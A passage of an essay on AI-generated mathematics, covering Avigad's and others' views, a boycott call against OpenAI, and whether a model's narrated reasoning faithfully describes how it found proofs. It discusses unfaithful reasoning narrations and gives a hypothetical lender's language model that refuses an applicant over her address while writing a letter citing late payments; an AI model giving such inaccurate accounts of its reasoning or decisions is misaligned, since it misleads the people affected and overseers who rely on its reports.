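Avigad returned to the subject in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (August 2026), where he complains that the race to settle famous conjectures with language models is crowding out better uses of AI, such as finding patterns in mathematical data, searching for interesting objects and building well-organized formal libraries. He wants future mathematicians to have basic competence with these tools, and some of them to invent new ones. If mathematicians could only advise people to rely on ChatGPT, he argues, scientists and engineers would have little reason to consult them.

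The organizers of a workshop in Leiden write in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians should shape this future together, which is close to Avigad's position. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) responds to similar appeals by Jarod Alper, Terence Tao and Akshay Venkatesh, and partly disagrees with them. The Association for Human Mathematics went much further after the October release, calling on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Avigad shares some of its worries, since he dislikes the thought of mathematics depending on big technology companies. But a boycott of one company would not by itself make the 722 manuscripts easier to understand. Mathematicians would still have to rewrite the proofs that matter, or persuade OpenAI to do it. The company has promised to fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI.

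### When an invented account does no harm

thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI released its ten results in August together with the model's narration of its thinking about each problem. The October release includes summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether such a narration accurately describes how the model found the proof. Given the experiments with hints, we shouldn't assume that it does.

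Someone trying to understand the proof may not need to know how the model found it. The puzzled reader of McKay's proof about finite groups needed a reason to count those lists of elements, and the simple case in his introduction gives her one, whether or not McKay started there. Similarly, a narration that shows why each step was worth trying, and helps the reader prove something new, is a good explanation of the proof even if the model took another route. She can check the proof separately, so the narration only has to show her a way to reach it.

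A refused loan applicant needs an explanation that gives the actual reason for the decision. If the lender's language model turned her down because of her address but wrote a sensible letter about late payments, she might learn something true about lending from the letter. But she might also spend two years paying every bill on time, reapply from the same address, and be refused again for the same reason.
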